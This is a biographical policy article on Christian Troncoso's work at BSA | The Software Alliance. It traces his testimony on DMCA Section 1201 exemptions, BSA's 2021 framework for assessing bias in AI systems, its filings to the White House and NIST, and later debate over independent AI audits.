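# Christian Troncoso: career in technology policy at BSA | The Software Alliance

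## Legal training and copyright work, up to 2020

Christian Troncoso is a US lawyer who represented the business software industry on copyright, data and artificial intelligence policy at the trade association BSA | The Software Alliance. He later moved to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. He holds a bachelor's degree from the University of Richmond, a J.D. (the standard US law degree) from the University of Denver, and an LL.M. (an advanced law degree) focused on intellectual property from The George Washington University.

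These facts come from three short biographies, one on BSA's policy blog and two published by think tanks, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The biographies share whole sentences, so they are probably based on a single text and are not independent sources. None of them gives a year for any degree.

Before BSA, Troncoso was Senior Counsel at the Entertainment Software Association, which represents video game publishers. The biographies say he advocated for those publishers in the United States and before foreign governments, but they give no dates for the job and name no filing, hearing or case. His first dated work for BSA was on a related subject, the digital locks that game publishers rely on to protect what they sell.

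### BSA and what a signature on its filings means

BSA, now called the Business Software Alliance, represents companies that sell software mainly to other businesses. In February 2018 it had 24 members, including Adobe, Apple, Autodesk, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, but not Amazon. BSA has long both lobbied governments and run programmes to make customers pay for the software they use. According to its staff page, a government relations team deals with Congress, the administration and the states, a global policy team works on the members' policy priorities, and a compliance team handles copyright enforcement against users, among other things. Troncoso worked on the policy side, where he developed BSA's positions on copyright, cybersecurity and privacy with its members, then presented them in written comments, at hearings, on panels and in blog posts.

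The earliest dated record of Troncoso at BSA is a comment he filed with the US Copyright Office on 12 February 2018. The biographies give no joining date, so he may have arrived well before that. The form lists the commenter as Troncoso "on behalf of" BSA. Like everything else he signed there, the comment states the association's position, which must be acceptable to two dozen companies with different interests. His signature shows that he was responsible for the filing, but not who drafted it or whether he privately agreed with it. Live testimony reveals a little more about a witness, because he has to decide on the spot what to concede, but he is still speaking for a client.

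Troncoso introduced himself as Policy Director at a hearing in April 2018, and BSA's *US* (2019), a notice for a copyright seminar that July, uses the same title. The ITIF biography, which mentions an event from February 2019, lists him as "Director, Policy", probably the same post. By June 2021, when BSA published its framework on AI bias, he was Senior Director, Policy, so he was promoted at some point in the two years after July 2019.

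### Breaking locks to save old software

Section 1201 of US copyright law dates from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. It bans people from breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and the ban can apply even to someone whose use of the work would not infringe copyright. The law therefore provides for temporary exemptions, which the government reviews every three years. People who want an exemption petition the Copyright Office, which collects written comments for and against and then holds hearings. The head of the office, the Register of Copyrights, makes a recommendation, and the Librarian of Congress decides. Petitioners must prove that their intended uses are lawful and that the ban is what prevents them. An exemption allows people to break the lock but not to trade in tools for doing so.

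In the seventh round, in 2018, the Software Preservation Network, a group of about 81 libraries, archives, museums and similar institutions, filed a petition together with the Library Copyright Alliance and Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic (2018), which coordinated the supporting witnesses. They wanted libraries, archives, museums and "other cultural heritage institutions" to be free to break the locks on software they had lawfully acquired, to preserve the programs and the files that open only in those programs. Kevin Amer of the Copyright Office described the typical case at the hearing of 12 April, recorded in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Roundtable* (2018). A library moves a program from a floppy disk to a modern computer, and the program will not start without the original floppy in the drive or a reply from an activation server that the publisher shut down years ago.

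BSA's written comment supported the exemption on the condition that it cover only works in "obsolete" formats, including programs no longer reasonably available on the market. BSA based its argument on three provisions of the Copyright Act.

- **Section 108** lets libraries make replacement copies when, among other cases, a format has become obsolete, meaning that the machine needed to read it is no longer made or reasonably available commercially. The Register had used this test for preservation exemptions in 2003 and 2006.
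- **Section 107**, on fair use, requires a judgement on the facts of each use. BSA argued that it could not support a general rule for systematic archiving, and quoted the Register to that effect.
- **Section 117** lets the owner of a program make a backup. BSA argued that copies made for researchers to use are not backups.

In the comment, BSA then argued that if a publisher still offers a program, the obstacle is the library's failure to agree a licence, not the lock. That is convincing for a product on sale at an ordinary price. BSA also wanted to exclude cases where the publisher is still in business but has never offered a licence for the use the library needs. The argument is weaker there, because the library has no terms to accept or refuse.

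BSA's condition was also looser than Section 108, which BSA had invoked. As Amer pointed out at the hearing, the statute's test is whether the machine is obsolete, so a discontinued program on a CD does not qualify as long as shops sell CD drives. Under BSA's wording, that program would qualify. The petitioners had meanwhile narrowed their request to software no longer reasonably available commercially, and by April the two sides' positions were close.

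Troncoso opened by saying that BSA was "completely comfortable" with what the preservation groups wanted to do. But he wondered whether they needed such a broad exemption, and suggested one for obsolete locks instead. If a library had a lawful copy and the lock was working normally, he could not see what was holding the library back. Regan Smith, who chaired the hearing for the Copyright Office, replied that a lock tied to a date might work exactly as designed but still block access because the date had passed. Jonathan Band, for the library alliance, added that most software companies of the past 30 or 40 years had failed and left behind every imaginable kind of protection, so the exemption should be as broad as possible. Troncoso's proposal would have left libraries shut out by working locks on products nobody sells. He did not press it, and said that BSA's concern was with "rightsizing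 the rules".

Troncoso's second proposal was more useful. The petitioners wanted the exemption to mention dependent files, such as a 1995 drawing that displays correctly only in the 1995 edition of the design program AutoCAD. Amer worried that this might allow people to copy files that were still on sale. Troncoso pointed out that in 2003 the Register had interpreted "obsolete format" to include any system needed to make a stored work perceptible. Under that interpretation, a file is in an obsolete format if its program is no longer available, and Section 108 could serve as the template for both programs and files. Henry Lowood, a curator at Stanford, thought Amer's worry was unfounded. He knew of no collection in which bypassing the copy protection on an obsolete program would give access to a file that was still commercially available.

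Troncoso also immediately agreed to conditions for the institutions: a public service mission, trained staff, lawfully acquired materials and reasonable digital security. The petitioners had accepted these conditions too.

The strongest opposition to the exemption came from Joint Creators and Copyright Owners, a coalition of film, music, game and book publishers. Its lawyer, Matthew Williams, also represented Troncoso's former employer, the Entertainment Software Association, at the hearing. Above all, Williams wanted the exemption to exclude video games, because publishers often rerelease old ones. Troncoso had once spoken for game publishers, but he now represented companies with less to lose from old software, and he took a milder position. BSA's comment did not ask for games to be excluded, and Troncoso left that argument to Williams.

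### Security research

BSA's *US* (2018), the association's notice of the April hearings, mentions only software preservation. But on 10 April Troncoso sat on a panel about security research, where he defended restrictions. A 2015 exemption already let researchers break locks to look for security flaws, subject to several limits. It applied mainly to consumer devices, and researchers had to work in a "controlled environment". Computer scientists including Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan asked the Office to remove both limits.

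Troncoso objected that dropping the device restriction would create an "exceptionally broad category", and that the researchers had to prove their case for all of it. He gave industrial control systems as an example. Regulators often require the operators of such systems to test them, so in some of these industries a researcher could presumably get permission. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Roundtable* (2018) for that day records testimony on how permission works in practice. Halderman said he could not even reach many manufacturers to report a flaw. Joseph Lorenzo Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, recalled a study in which academics who asked companies for authorisation succeeded perhaps ten or twenty per cent of the time. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another digital rights group, added that a vendor has a financial reason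 to refuse, since the research may embarrass it. Troncoso's point about regulated industries still holds, but it applies to only part of the category.

The dispute over the "controlled environment" was closer. Troncoso conceded that researchers needed an exemption even though some companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. But he argued that people other than the careful researchers in the room would also use it, and that the rule needed "reasonable safeguards" for them. He denied that "controlled environment" confined research to a laboratory, and suggested that the Office explain the term. He said that BSA members with large security research teams, including Microsoft, had not complained to him about the limits.

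Halderman asked in reply whether a home network would count as a controlled environment if someone invited him to test it. He did not know, and he would bear the risk. Blake Reid, who represented him, said the legal threat would come from the software's maker, not the homeowner. The maker's lawyers could search the exemption for any doubtful word and cite it in a letter to the researcher's university. The silence of BSA's members is therefore weak evidence, since Microsoft has its own lawyers and a strong position in any dispute with another vendor, while a professor may have neither. Troncoso had also partly conceded that the phrase needed explaining when he asked the Office to explain it. The researchers' evidence was incomplete too. When Smith pressed Harley Geiger of the security company Rapid7 on the related requirement to obey all other laws, Geiger could not name a project that anyone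 had abandoned because of Section 1201 alone.

U.S. Copyright Office (2018) published the final rule on 26 October, and it took effect two days later. On preservation, BSA got roughly the limit it had asked for. The Librarian exempted lawfully acquired programs that are no longer reasonably available commercially, along with the files that depend on them, provided the institution keeps the programs on its premises. A separate exemption covered video games. On security research, BSA mostly lost. The Librarian dropped the list of device types and struck out the word "controlled", so researchers could work in any environment designed to avoid harm. They still had to own the device lawfully or have permission from the system's owner or operator, and to obey other laws. Several other trade groups had argued along the same lines as BSA, so nobody can trace either result to Troncoso's testimony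 in particular.

### Text mining and open data

The other part of his work in these years concerned access to data, which is more closely related to AI. Text and data mining is the automated analysis of large bodies of text or data. A computer usually has to copy the works to analyse them, and in Europe that copying needs either permission or an exception in copyright law. In 2016 the European Commission proposed such an exception as Article 3 of a new Copyright Directive. It would have let research organisations mine works they already had lawful access to, for scientific research. It would not have helped companies mining text for commercial purposes, and BSA's members sell software to companies.

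Troncoso discussed Article 3 in an undated post on the BSA blog, written a week before the European Parliament was to vote on what he called one of its "most controversial files". The Parliament held plenary votes on the directive in July and September 2018 and in March 2019, so the post dates from shortly before one of those. The directive enacted in 2019 kept Article 3 for research, extended it to cultural heritage institutions, and added an Article 4 that lets anyone with lawful access mine works for any purpose, unless the rights holder has reserved that right. Training AI models on copyrighted text involves this kind of copying, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of general-purpose models to respect reservations made under Article 4.

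A second undated post, on data sharing, began from BSA's view that unnecessary barriers to exchanging data are "lost opportunities". On 7 February 2019, ITIF held an event on the OPEN Government Data Act, which requires federal agencies to publish their data in open, machine-readable formats by default. President Trump had signed the act on 14 January. ITIF's page lists the event under Troncoso's name and gives its question as what Congress and the administration should do next, but does not include his answer.

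Only some of this work was relevant to machine learning. The mining exception bears on it directly, since it governs the copying of material from which a system can learn. Open government data and easier data sharing are also relevant, but companies wanted both for many ordinary purposes. The preservation comment is unrelated. Troncoso also continued his older copyright work. At the US Patent and Trademark Office's July 2019 seminar, he sat on a panel about software business models and piracy, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2021) lists him, misspelled as "Troncosa", among the panellists in the next round of exemptions. The BSA biography that calls him Senior Director lists his subjects as copyright, cybersecurity and privacy and doesn't mention AI, even though it appears on a page that carries his post about the AI bias framework.

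## The 2021 framework on AI bias

BSA published *Confronting Bias*, a framework for finding and reducing bias in AI systems, on 8 June 2021. In a press release the same day, BSA (2021) asked governments to require private companies to carry out impact assessments on high-risk uses of AI. In an impact assessment, an organisation identifies the harms a system may cause and records its efforts to reduce them. BSA offered the framework as a manual for companies and a model for lawmakers. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act that April, and Victoria Espinel, BSA's president, said BSA would work with the EU, the United States and others to get legislation passed.

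### Troncoso's part

The press release quotes Espinel and then Troncoso, who was by then Senior Director. He warned that without safeguards AI could create "feedback loops that may entrench and exacerbate historical inequities", and compared managing bias to managing cybersecurity and privacy, two subjects he already handled for BSA. A blog post published under his name (BSA, 2021) introduced the framework. He described a flawed AI system that US hospitals had used to choose patients for extra care, and called the framework a "playbook" for avoiding such failures. He also supported legally requiring assessments of high-risk systems, because they could create "strong market incentives for effective risk management".

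Three weeks later, Metz (2021) quoted him again in the New York Times article *Using AI to Find Bias in AI*. "Some sort of legislation or regulation is inevitable," Troncoso said, and every terrible story about AI "chips away at public trust and faith". This probably also explains why a trade association would ask for regulation. If rules were coming anyway, BSA's members would be better off helping to design them.

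Troncoso was therefore one of the framework's two public voices in June 2021, but nothing shows that he wrote it or led the project. The document names no author, and BSA credits "a vast body of research" and the experience of "leading AI developers". The signed blog post doesn't prove that he wrote the framework, because BSA's staff reused each other's text. Troncoso's sentence about the framework's "detailed methodology" for impact assessments reappears word for word in his colleague Aaron Cooper's written testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives that October. Part of Troncoso's press quotation also matches a sentence in the framework.

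### What BSA means by bias

BSA applies the term "AI bias" to systems that "systematically and unjustifiably yield less favorable, unfair, or harmful outcomes" for particular demographic groups. Under this definition, a difference in outcomes is not bias if it can be justified. In BSA's lending example, a credit model may use income, which correlates with gender but also affects whether someone can repay a loan. The model should leave out shoe size, which also correlates with gender but has nothing to do with repayment. Most real inputs fall between these two, and the organisation that builds the system has to decide which differences it can justify.

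BSA names eight types of bias and places each at a stage in the life of a system.

| Stage | Type of bias | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Problem formulation | The system rests on a false assumption, or predicts a poor stand-in for what matters | Researchers in Shanghai tried to predict "criminality" from photographs of faces |
| Design | Historical | The training data reflect past discrimination | A British medical school built an admissions system from its own past decisions, which had disfavoured women and minorities |
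| Design | Sampling | The training data do not match the population | A Boston smartphone app for reporting potholes drew too many of its reports from affluent areas |
| Design | Labelling | The people who label the data bring in their own prejudices | Systems that learned from the image database ImageNet were more likely to classify Black people as "offenders" |
| Development | Proxy | An input correlates closely with a sensitive trait | Mac ownership may help predict loan repayment, but it also correlates with race |
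| Development | Aggregation | A single model ignores differences between groups | The risk of complications from diabetes varies by ethnicity |
| Deployment | Deployment | Real conditions differ from the training data, or change over time | A company tests a system in one country and uses it in another with very different demographics |
| Deployment | Misuse | Someone uses the system for a purpose its developer did not intend | None given |

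The stages are less distinct than the table suggests, since BSA lists aggregation bias under deployment in one chapter and under development in another. Half of the types arise before anyone has trained a model, so a company that tests only the finished product starts looking for bias late. BSA also accepts that some ideas, such as reading criminality from a face, may be too biased for any public use.

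### Governance and the impact assessment

The framework's two main parts are a governance structure and a process for impact assessments. For governance, BSA wants each organisation to adopt and periodically review formal policies that set its objectives, its procedures for handling risk and the benchmarks for checking whether staff follow them. BSA suggests splitting the work among three teams: engineers and domain experts who build the product, a compliance team that oversees the assessments, and a governance team, ideally led by senior managers, that maintains the whole risk-management system. Staff should have a clear way to report problems to executives, and executives should make the "go/no-go" decision on high-risk systems.

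The impact assessment includes an estimate of how much harm the system could do. Not every system needs a full assessment. BSA's example of a low-risk system is software that recognises the fonts in a document. To decide whether a system needs a full assessment, an organisation should consider four things:

- how much the system's decisions affect people, for instance their access to credit or housing
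- the setting and purpose, with healthcare, transport and finance as examples of high-risk fields
- how far a person supervises the system, since advice to a skilled professional is usually less risky than a fully automated decision
- whether the training data describe human characteristics or behaviour

BSA gives no score or threshold for combining these, so each organisation classifies its own systems. This works for a voluntary manual, but a legislature making assessments compulsory would have to decide which systems need them.

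The framework's detailed guidance is in tables of more than 50 "diagnostic statements", each describing something an organisation should do or document. By a rough count, 30 of them belong to the impact assessment and the rest are best practices for reducing risk, although Cooper's written testimony gives a figure of more than 40 for the assessment. Many of the statements have explanatory comments. BSA also lists tools for each stage, including software from its members IBM and Microsoft and academic work such as Aequitas, the University of Chicago's bias audit toolkit.

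Most of the statements concern record-keeping. During design, the team writes down what the system is for, whom it may affect, how the team will measure fairness and where the data came from. During development, it records why it chose its inputs and type of model, then tests accuracy and error rates across demographic groups. People who did not build the system should review the test results. Before deployment, the organisation names who is responsible for the system's outputs and plans how to detect failures, respond to them and, if necessary, retire the system.

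### Dividing the work between developer and deployer

BSA's members mostly sell software to other businesses, so they care a lot about which duties fall on the seller. In BSA's terms, the AI developer is the organisation that designs and builds a system, and the AI deployer is the organisation that adopts and uses it. A company that builds a system for its own use is both. BSA says nobody can assign every duty in the abstract, but it describes three common arrangements.

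With a **universal, static model**, the developer gives all its customers the same finished model and carries most of the responsibility. With a **customisable model**, the customer can adapt or retrain the model on its own data, and the two share responsibility. With a **bespoke model**, the developer trains a model for one customer on that customer's data. The two again share responsibility, but most of it falls on the customer.

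This division makes practical sense because, as Cooper testified, some customers have privacy or other reasons for not letting the developer see the data they use for retraining, so the developer cannot check that data. But the division also suits BSA's members, because their share of the duties shrinks as the customer's data play a larger part. It is least convincing for bespoke models, where the developer still does the training and probably knows more than the customer about how models fail.

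BSA partly deals with this by requiring the developer and deployer to exchange information. The developer should document the system's capabilities, limits and intended uses in enough detail for the deployer to run its own assessment. The deployer should read that documentation before using the system, train its staff and monitor the results. If the developer leaves out something important, the deployer's assessment will probably miss it too.

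### The hospital system, step by step

BSA describes the hospital system in the framework but does not apply the diagnostic statements to it. Applying them shows which ones would have helped.

Hospitals used the system to identify patients who needed urgent or additional care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that it gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. The system was supposed to predict healthcare needs, but it used past costs as an easily available substitute. Minority patients historically had less access to care, so their costs understated their needs. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one received $8,000 of care last year and the other, who had trouble getting appointments, received $5,000. A model that ranks patients by cost will put the first ahead of the second, even if its cost predictions are perfect.

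Two statements from the start of the design stage could expose the error. Under one, the team documents the purpose of the system, which here is to find patients who need care. Under the other, it defines the model's intended effects. In its comment on that statement, BSA asks what the model is meant to predict, and the accurate answer is "healthcare costs". Anyone comparing the two answers can ask whether cost is a good measure of need. However, a team that already thinks of cost as need may write "healthcare needs" in both places, and the records will look consistent.

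A later statement calls for examining the data for historical biases, which gives the team another chance to catch the problem. A reviewer who knows that Black patients have had less access to care should be suspicious of spending records, which is why BSA wants data reviewers with varied expertise and experience. The neighbouring check, on whether the data represent the population, would not help, because the records could include the right proportion of Black patients and still show too little spending on each of them.

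The checks during development are weaker, because they take the prediction target as given. BSA says a developer should use an input that correlates with a sensitive trait only if it has "a strong logical relationship" to the target. Once the team has made cost the target, past spending meets this standard because it is closely related to future spending. The bias test can also miss the disparity if the team compares predicted costs with actual costs, because the model may be equally accurate for Black and white patients. The disparity appears only if the team compares equally sick patients, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, which requires a measure of illness that doesn't depend on spending.

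BSA leaves this choice to the developer. It cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who counted at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, and notes that no system can satisfy all of them at once. Under the framework, the developer should choose measures that suit the system and any legal requirements, and record why it chose or rejected each one. BSA is right that no single measure suits every system, but some are plainly better than others for this one, and BSA does not tell the team to compare equally sick patients. A later reviewer could at least challenge the team's written reasons.

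A team that found the disparity could still decide to go ahead. One statement requires only that the team record why it considered any risks it has not reduced acceptable. BSA sets no level of disparity at which a project must stop.

The error is unlikely to be caught after launch. Monitoring for drift compares new data with the training data, and spending would understate need in both. BSA also recommends a way for people to appeal consequential decisions, but a patient whom the hospital never refers for extra care may not know that the system scored them.

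The framework could have prevented this failure, mainly through its opening questions, if someone on the team understood the history behind the data. But it was outside researchers who found the problem, as Meg King of the Wilson Center, a think tank, pointed out at a House hearing that October (House Committee on Financial Services, *Beyond I, Robot*, 2022). BSA's process depends mainly on people inside the organisation, and in 2022 a dispute arose over whether the law should also require outside audits.

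### Hearings in Washington and Brussels

Cooper, who led BSA's global policy team, presented the framework to the House Financial Services Committee's Task Force on Artificial Intelligence on 13 October 2021. He attached the full text to his testimony and told the members that BSA had modelled it on frameworks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The Republican members asked Cooper friendly questions. Anthony Gonzalez asked why flexibility mattered, and Cooper answered that one set of rules could not cover everything from children's video recommendations to software that helps farmers raise crop yields. Barry Loudermilk asked whether thorough records of an algorithm's inputs would help find the source of bias. Cooper agreed and said companies should also record how they judged the risks and what they did about them, so that they could later "go back and audit"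 a failure.

Other people at the hearing were less confident in records. King observed that the code behind some systems changes so often that records of it soon become complicated. Sean Casten, a Democrat who had once run a utility, said he had built an algorithm that predicted the company's revenue very well, but he had no idea how it worked. BSA partly addresses this problem by advising developers to avoid "inscrutable models" where both the risk and the potential impact of bias are high. Two other witnesses, Meredith Broussard of New York University and Miriam Vogel of the nonprofit EqualAI, recommended regular audits of algorithms. After Broussard mentioned software that tests for 21 kinds of fairness, the chairman, Bill Foster, said he was keen to know which of them she would advocate, a choice BSA had left to developers.

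BSA also submitted the framework to NIST, which had asked for public comments while preparing a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. BSA later wrote that it had presented its own framework at NIST's October 2021 workshop on the subject. It is not clear who spoke for BSA there.

On 30 November Espinel spoke to the European Parliament's special committee on AI. The minutes, European Parliament's *Procès-verbal* (2021), list her on the first of two panels, with Michael O'Flaherty of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now. Dana Rao, general counsel of BSA member Adobe, sat on the second. The event page, European Parliament's *AIDA hearing on "AI and Bias"* (2021), links to BSA's framework as background reading.

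In *Navigating the AI frontier*, Chiappetta (2023) analysed what the committee's members said at the hearing. The study does not report Espinel's replies or connect any of the members' remarks with BSA's framework, but several of the remarks are relevant to BSA's approach.

Kim Van Sparrentak, a Green, asked whether some decisions should be left to people who can explain them, rather than to an algorithm "with a human somewhere in the loop". BSA says human supervision can lower a system's risk, but that having a supervisor does not in itself make the system safe. Van Sparrentak's question goes further, because a person may approve an algorithm's recommendation without being able to say why it was right. Elena Kountoura of the Left group wanted an obligation to "report, explain or justify" algorithmic decisions. The records BSA recommends could support such explanations, but they are meant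 mostly for staff, executives and business customers, and BSA leaves developers free to decide what to tell the public.

Pernando Barrena Arza, also of the Left, asked about governments, citing Austria, which had scored people's job prospects to decide who got services, and the Netherlands, which had used algorithms to look for benefit fraud, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods. A public agency could use BSA's framework as a deployer, but in June BSA had asked for a legal duty only on private companies.

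Pilar del Castillo Vera, of the centre-right European People's Party, took a position close to BSA's. She said that even a rigorously tested system might produce biased results in use, and that the best measure of fairness depends on the nature of the system. Both points are in the framework, so she may have read it, but others besides BSA had made them too.

The objection that applies most directly to BSA's approach came from an earlier hearing on data strategy, on 30 September. Alessandra Basso, of the right-wing Identity and Democracy group, warned that facial recognition "left in the hands of a system of self-checks" would give great power to the companies providing it. She was not talking about BSA, but under BSA's framework companies do check themselves. A law of the kind BSA wanted would make those checks compulsory. Their reliability would depend on who could see the results and what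 happened to a company that did them badly, and the framework does not settle either point.

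## Letters to the White House and NIST in 2022, and the move to Amazon

In November 2021 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited the public to help it write a "Bill of Rights for an Automated Society", a statement of what people may expect from systems that make decisions about them. BSA (2022) replied on 13 January in a letter that Troncoso signed as Senior Director, Policy. In April he signed BSA's comments on the first draft of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Both filings drew heavily on the framework BSA had published the year before.

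### The White House letter

BSA wanted the Bill of Rights to encourage organisations to carry out an impact assessment before deploying any high-risk AI system. It reasoned that people deserve some assurance that a company has checked a system that could affect their civil rights or access to important opportunities. Impact assessments already served this purpose in environmental and data protection. BSA argued that, because technical standards for AI were still immature, assessments by the companies that build or use the systems were "the most effective tool for promoting transparency and accountability".

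The word "encourage" was weaker than BSA's position in June 2021, when it asked governments to require assessments. BSA probably softened its request because the science office, which received the letter, cannot make rules for companies. The claim about transparency is harder to accept, because BSA did not ask in the letter for companies to publish the results or send them to a regulator. An assessment kept private may make a company more careful, but it gives the public little assurance.

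BSA also asked for a comprehensive review of civil rights and consumer law, on the principle that discrimination should be just as unlawful when a company uses AI. Each enforcement agency would check whether its legal powers still fitted the technology and whether it had the resources to pursue violations. Because many agencies enforce civil rights law, BSA wanted the science office to coordinate them. The administration could then fill any gaps with funding and guidance, and ask Congress to change the law where necessary. This request partly makes up for the weakness of the first, because a company's internal assessment does little for a rejected job applicant, who needs an agency with the power and staff to investigate.

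In October 2022, the science office published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which had no legal force. It endorsed impact assessments, but it also called for independent evaluation and for publishing the results whenever possible, neither of which BSA's letter had requested. In April 2023, four federal agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, jointly stated that their existing powers covered automated systems. The statement addressed part of BSA's question about legal authority but did not include the review of gaps and resources that BSA had proposed.

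### The comments to NIST

NIST's framework divides AI risk management into four functions. Organisations "map" a system's context and possible effects, "measure" its risks, "manage" those risks, and "govern" the whole process through policies and clear responsibilities. In January 2022, BSA commented on a concept paper in an unsigned submission that already asked for a category on impact assessments and criteria for judging which applications were high-risk. NIST released a full draft on 17 March. Troncoso signed BSA's response, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), on 29 April.

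His main complaint was that the draft seemed to assume that one organisation could see and control the whole life of a system. The mapping function, for example, covered both the setting in which a system would operate and the selection of its training data. An employer that buys software to screen job applicants may know nothing about the training data, and the vendor may not know whether the employer uses the scores to rank people or to reject them. BSA asked NIST to explain, as BSA's own framework did, that developers and deployers often share responsibility in proportions that vary with the type of model. It did not want NIST to draw "bright lines" between them.

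BSA also disputed the draft's statement that designers and developers directly control a system's accuracy and reliability. It said a developer may lose that control once another company deploys the system. This objection is fair for software that a customer retrains on its own data, but less persuasive for a model that the vendor hosts and updates.

BSA suggested that NIST adopt impact assessments, which NIST had itself described in a publication on bias, and add a worked example of a hypothetical system. The draft organised risk around characteristics of the system, such as accuracy, robustness, explainability and privacy, and BSA feared that organisations would examine these in isolation from the system's effects on people. The hospital system in BSA's own framework, for example, could predict costs accurately and still direct care away from Black patients.

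BSA then turned to the number of systems involved. Even email programs use machine learning to catch spam, so no organisation could assess every AI feature it relies on. It should start with "consequential" systems, and BSA offered three questions for finding them:

- Is the system vital to the organisation's ability to operate?
- Does it have legal effects on people, or help decide whether they qualify for important opportunities?
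- Could it cause significant physical or psychological injury, or otherwise threaten someone's human rights?

In its comments on shared responsibility, BSA had also questioned the word "auditors" in the draft's list of people who evaluate AI systems. BSA wanted NIST to say that auditors could be a company's own employees. Otherwise, readers might think that NIST meant only outside firms and infer a policy preference that NIST did not intend.

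BSA wanted reviewers to be separate from the people who built a system, but not necessarily from the company. With its comments, it sent a chart comparing its framework with NIST's draft. The draft said that an independent third party, or experts who had not been front-line developers, should ideally judge whether a system's benefits outweighed its risks. BSA recommended extending "independent layers of review" to the governance function as well.

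### What NIST adopted

NIST published the final framework on 26 January 2023. It is close to BSA's comments in several places.

| BSA's request in April 2022 | The final framework |
|---|---|
| Treat risk management as shared | Says that responsibilities and knowledge differ by role, and that developers often do not know how others will use a system. Gives no method for dividing the duties |
| Use impact assessments | Lists impact assessment among the tasks of AI risk management, and asks organisations to describe effects on individuals, groups and society. Keeps its list of system characteristics and gives no worked example |
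| Put consequential systems first | Suggests a higher initial priority for systems that use sensitive data or affect people. Does not adopt BSA's three questions |
| Say that auditors may be in-house | Accepts internal experts who were not front-line developers, independent assessors, or both, for regular assessments. Does not define "auditors" |

These matches are weak evidence of BSA's influence, because other organisations wanted some of the same things. Microsoft (2022), a BSA member that also lobbied NIST directly, wrote that the second draft had incorporated feedback from "Microsoft and others" on impact assessments. BSA (2022) welcomed the change in its September comments on that draft, but repeated its complaint that the framework assumed an organisation has full control of a system throughout its life.

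The September comments are better evidence that BSA may have influenced the framework. The second draft referred to feedback from "external stakeholders", and BSA proposed changing this to stakeholders "external to the team that developed or deployed the AI system". The final framework uses the same phrase about the team, and NIST may well have taken it from BSA. BSA also wanted the need for outside consultation to vary with risk, and the final text makes it depend on each organisation's tolerance for risk. Shaundra Watson, not Troncoso, signed the September comments, although they build on his request about auditors.

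Under the new phrase, colleagues in another department count as external to the team, so an organisation could satisfy that provision by consulting only its own employees. NIST did not fully accept BSA's view, however. The final framework also says that independent review can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest.

### In-house assessment or outside audits

NIST could leave the choice of assessor open because its framework is voluntary, but a legislature that requires assessments has to decide whether companies may assess themselves.

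In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini argued that the law should require independent audits of AI systems against clear standards. They also wanted companies to disclose the main findings and to tell people when an algorithm was making decisions about them. The case for outside auditors is mostly about incentives, because an employee who finds a serious fault has to report it to the company that pays their salary and wants to sell or use the product. Publication lets others challenge the method as well as the result, as outside researchers did with the hospital system.

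The industry replied at length at a New York State Senate hearing on 15 January 2026 about the New York AI Act, a bill that would require audits. *Hearing Report* (Gonzalez, 2026) is the main account, but it is not neutral, because Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who wrote it, chaired the hearing and sponsors the bill. Meghan Pensyl, a policy director at BSA, testified that no professional body certifies AI auditors and that the standards for evaluating systems are still developing. She also warned that auditors might need access to trade secrets and consumers' personal data.

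Alex Spyropoulos of Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies in New York, added that without agreed standards, companies would feel pressure to choose auditors who gave favourable results. That danger is real, but a company's own staff have the same conflict of interest, and usually a stronger one. The danger is a reason to regulate auditors, and Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini had suggested accrediting them.

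Pensyl's description of the profession may be accurate, but BSA made a similar point about standards in its letter to the White House four years earlier. The shortage of AI auditors could last indefinitely if legislatures wait for it to end before requiring audits, because few people will train for the job while hardly anyone has to hire an auditor. A legislature could phase in the requirement, starting with uses that already have standards.

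The concern about confidential data is stronger, since every additional person with access to a system is a security risk. But Spyropoulos proposed an outside check that avoids much of this problem, in which the state attorney general would run "fair AI testing" modelled on secret shoppers. Testers could, for instance, send an employer pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race, then compare the answers. They would not need to see the software or anyone's personal data. Such tests would suit hiring and lending, where anyone can apply. They would be much harder to use on the hospital system, which scored patients from their medical spending records.

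Alex Alonso of the Society for Human Resource Management objected to the bill, telling the senators that HR departments lack the technical capacity to audit AI tools. This is also a problem for in-house assessment, because if employers cannot examine the software they buy, they will have to rely largely on what the vendor tells them.

Experience in New York City partly supports both sides. Since July 2023 the city has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. Alonso said that unclear definitions in the law led some employers to do more than it required and others to delay adopting the tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Because employers decide for themselves whether the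 law covers their tools, the researchers could not tell which of the others were breaking it.

The industry said less about disclosure. Senator John Liu asked Alonso why the industry objected to transparency and, according to Gonzalez, got no direct answer. BSA addressed part of the question that summer in a letter to the US Senate Commerce Committee. It accepted that regulators could request documents when a company may have broken the law, but opposed routine reporting as burdensome and likely to expose sensitive information (BSA, 2026). However, a regulator first needs a reason to suspect something, and people who are unaware of a system, as the hospital patients may have been, are unlikely to complain.

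### Leaving BSA

The latest dated document that shows Troncoso at BSA is *Standard Technical Measures and Section 512* (2022), BSA's letter to the Copyright Office. He signed it on 27 May 2022, still as Senior Director, Policy. BSA's website lists it under 29 April, only two days after the Copyright Office published its questions, but the date on the letter is more reliable.

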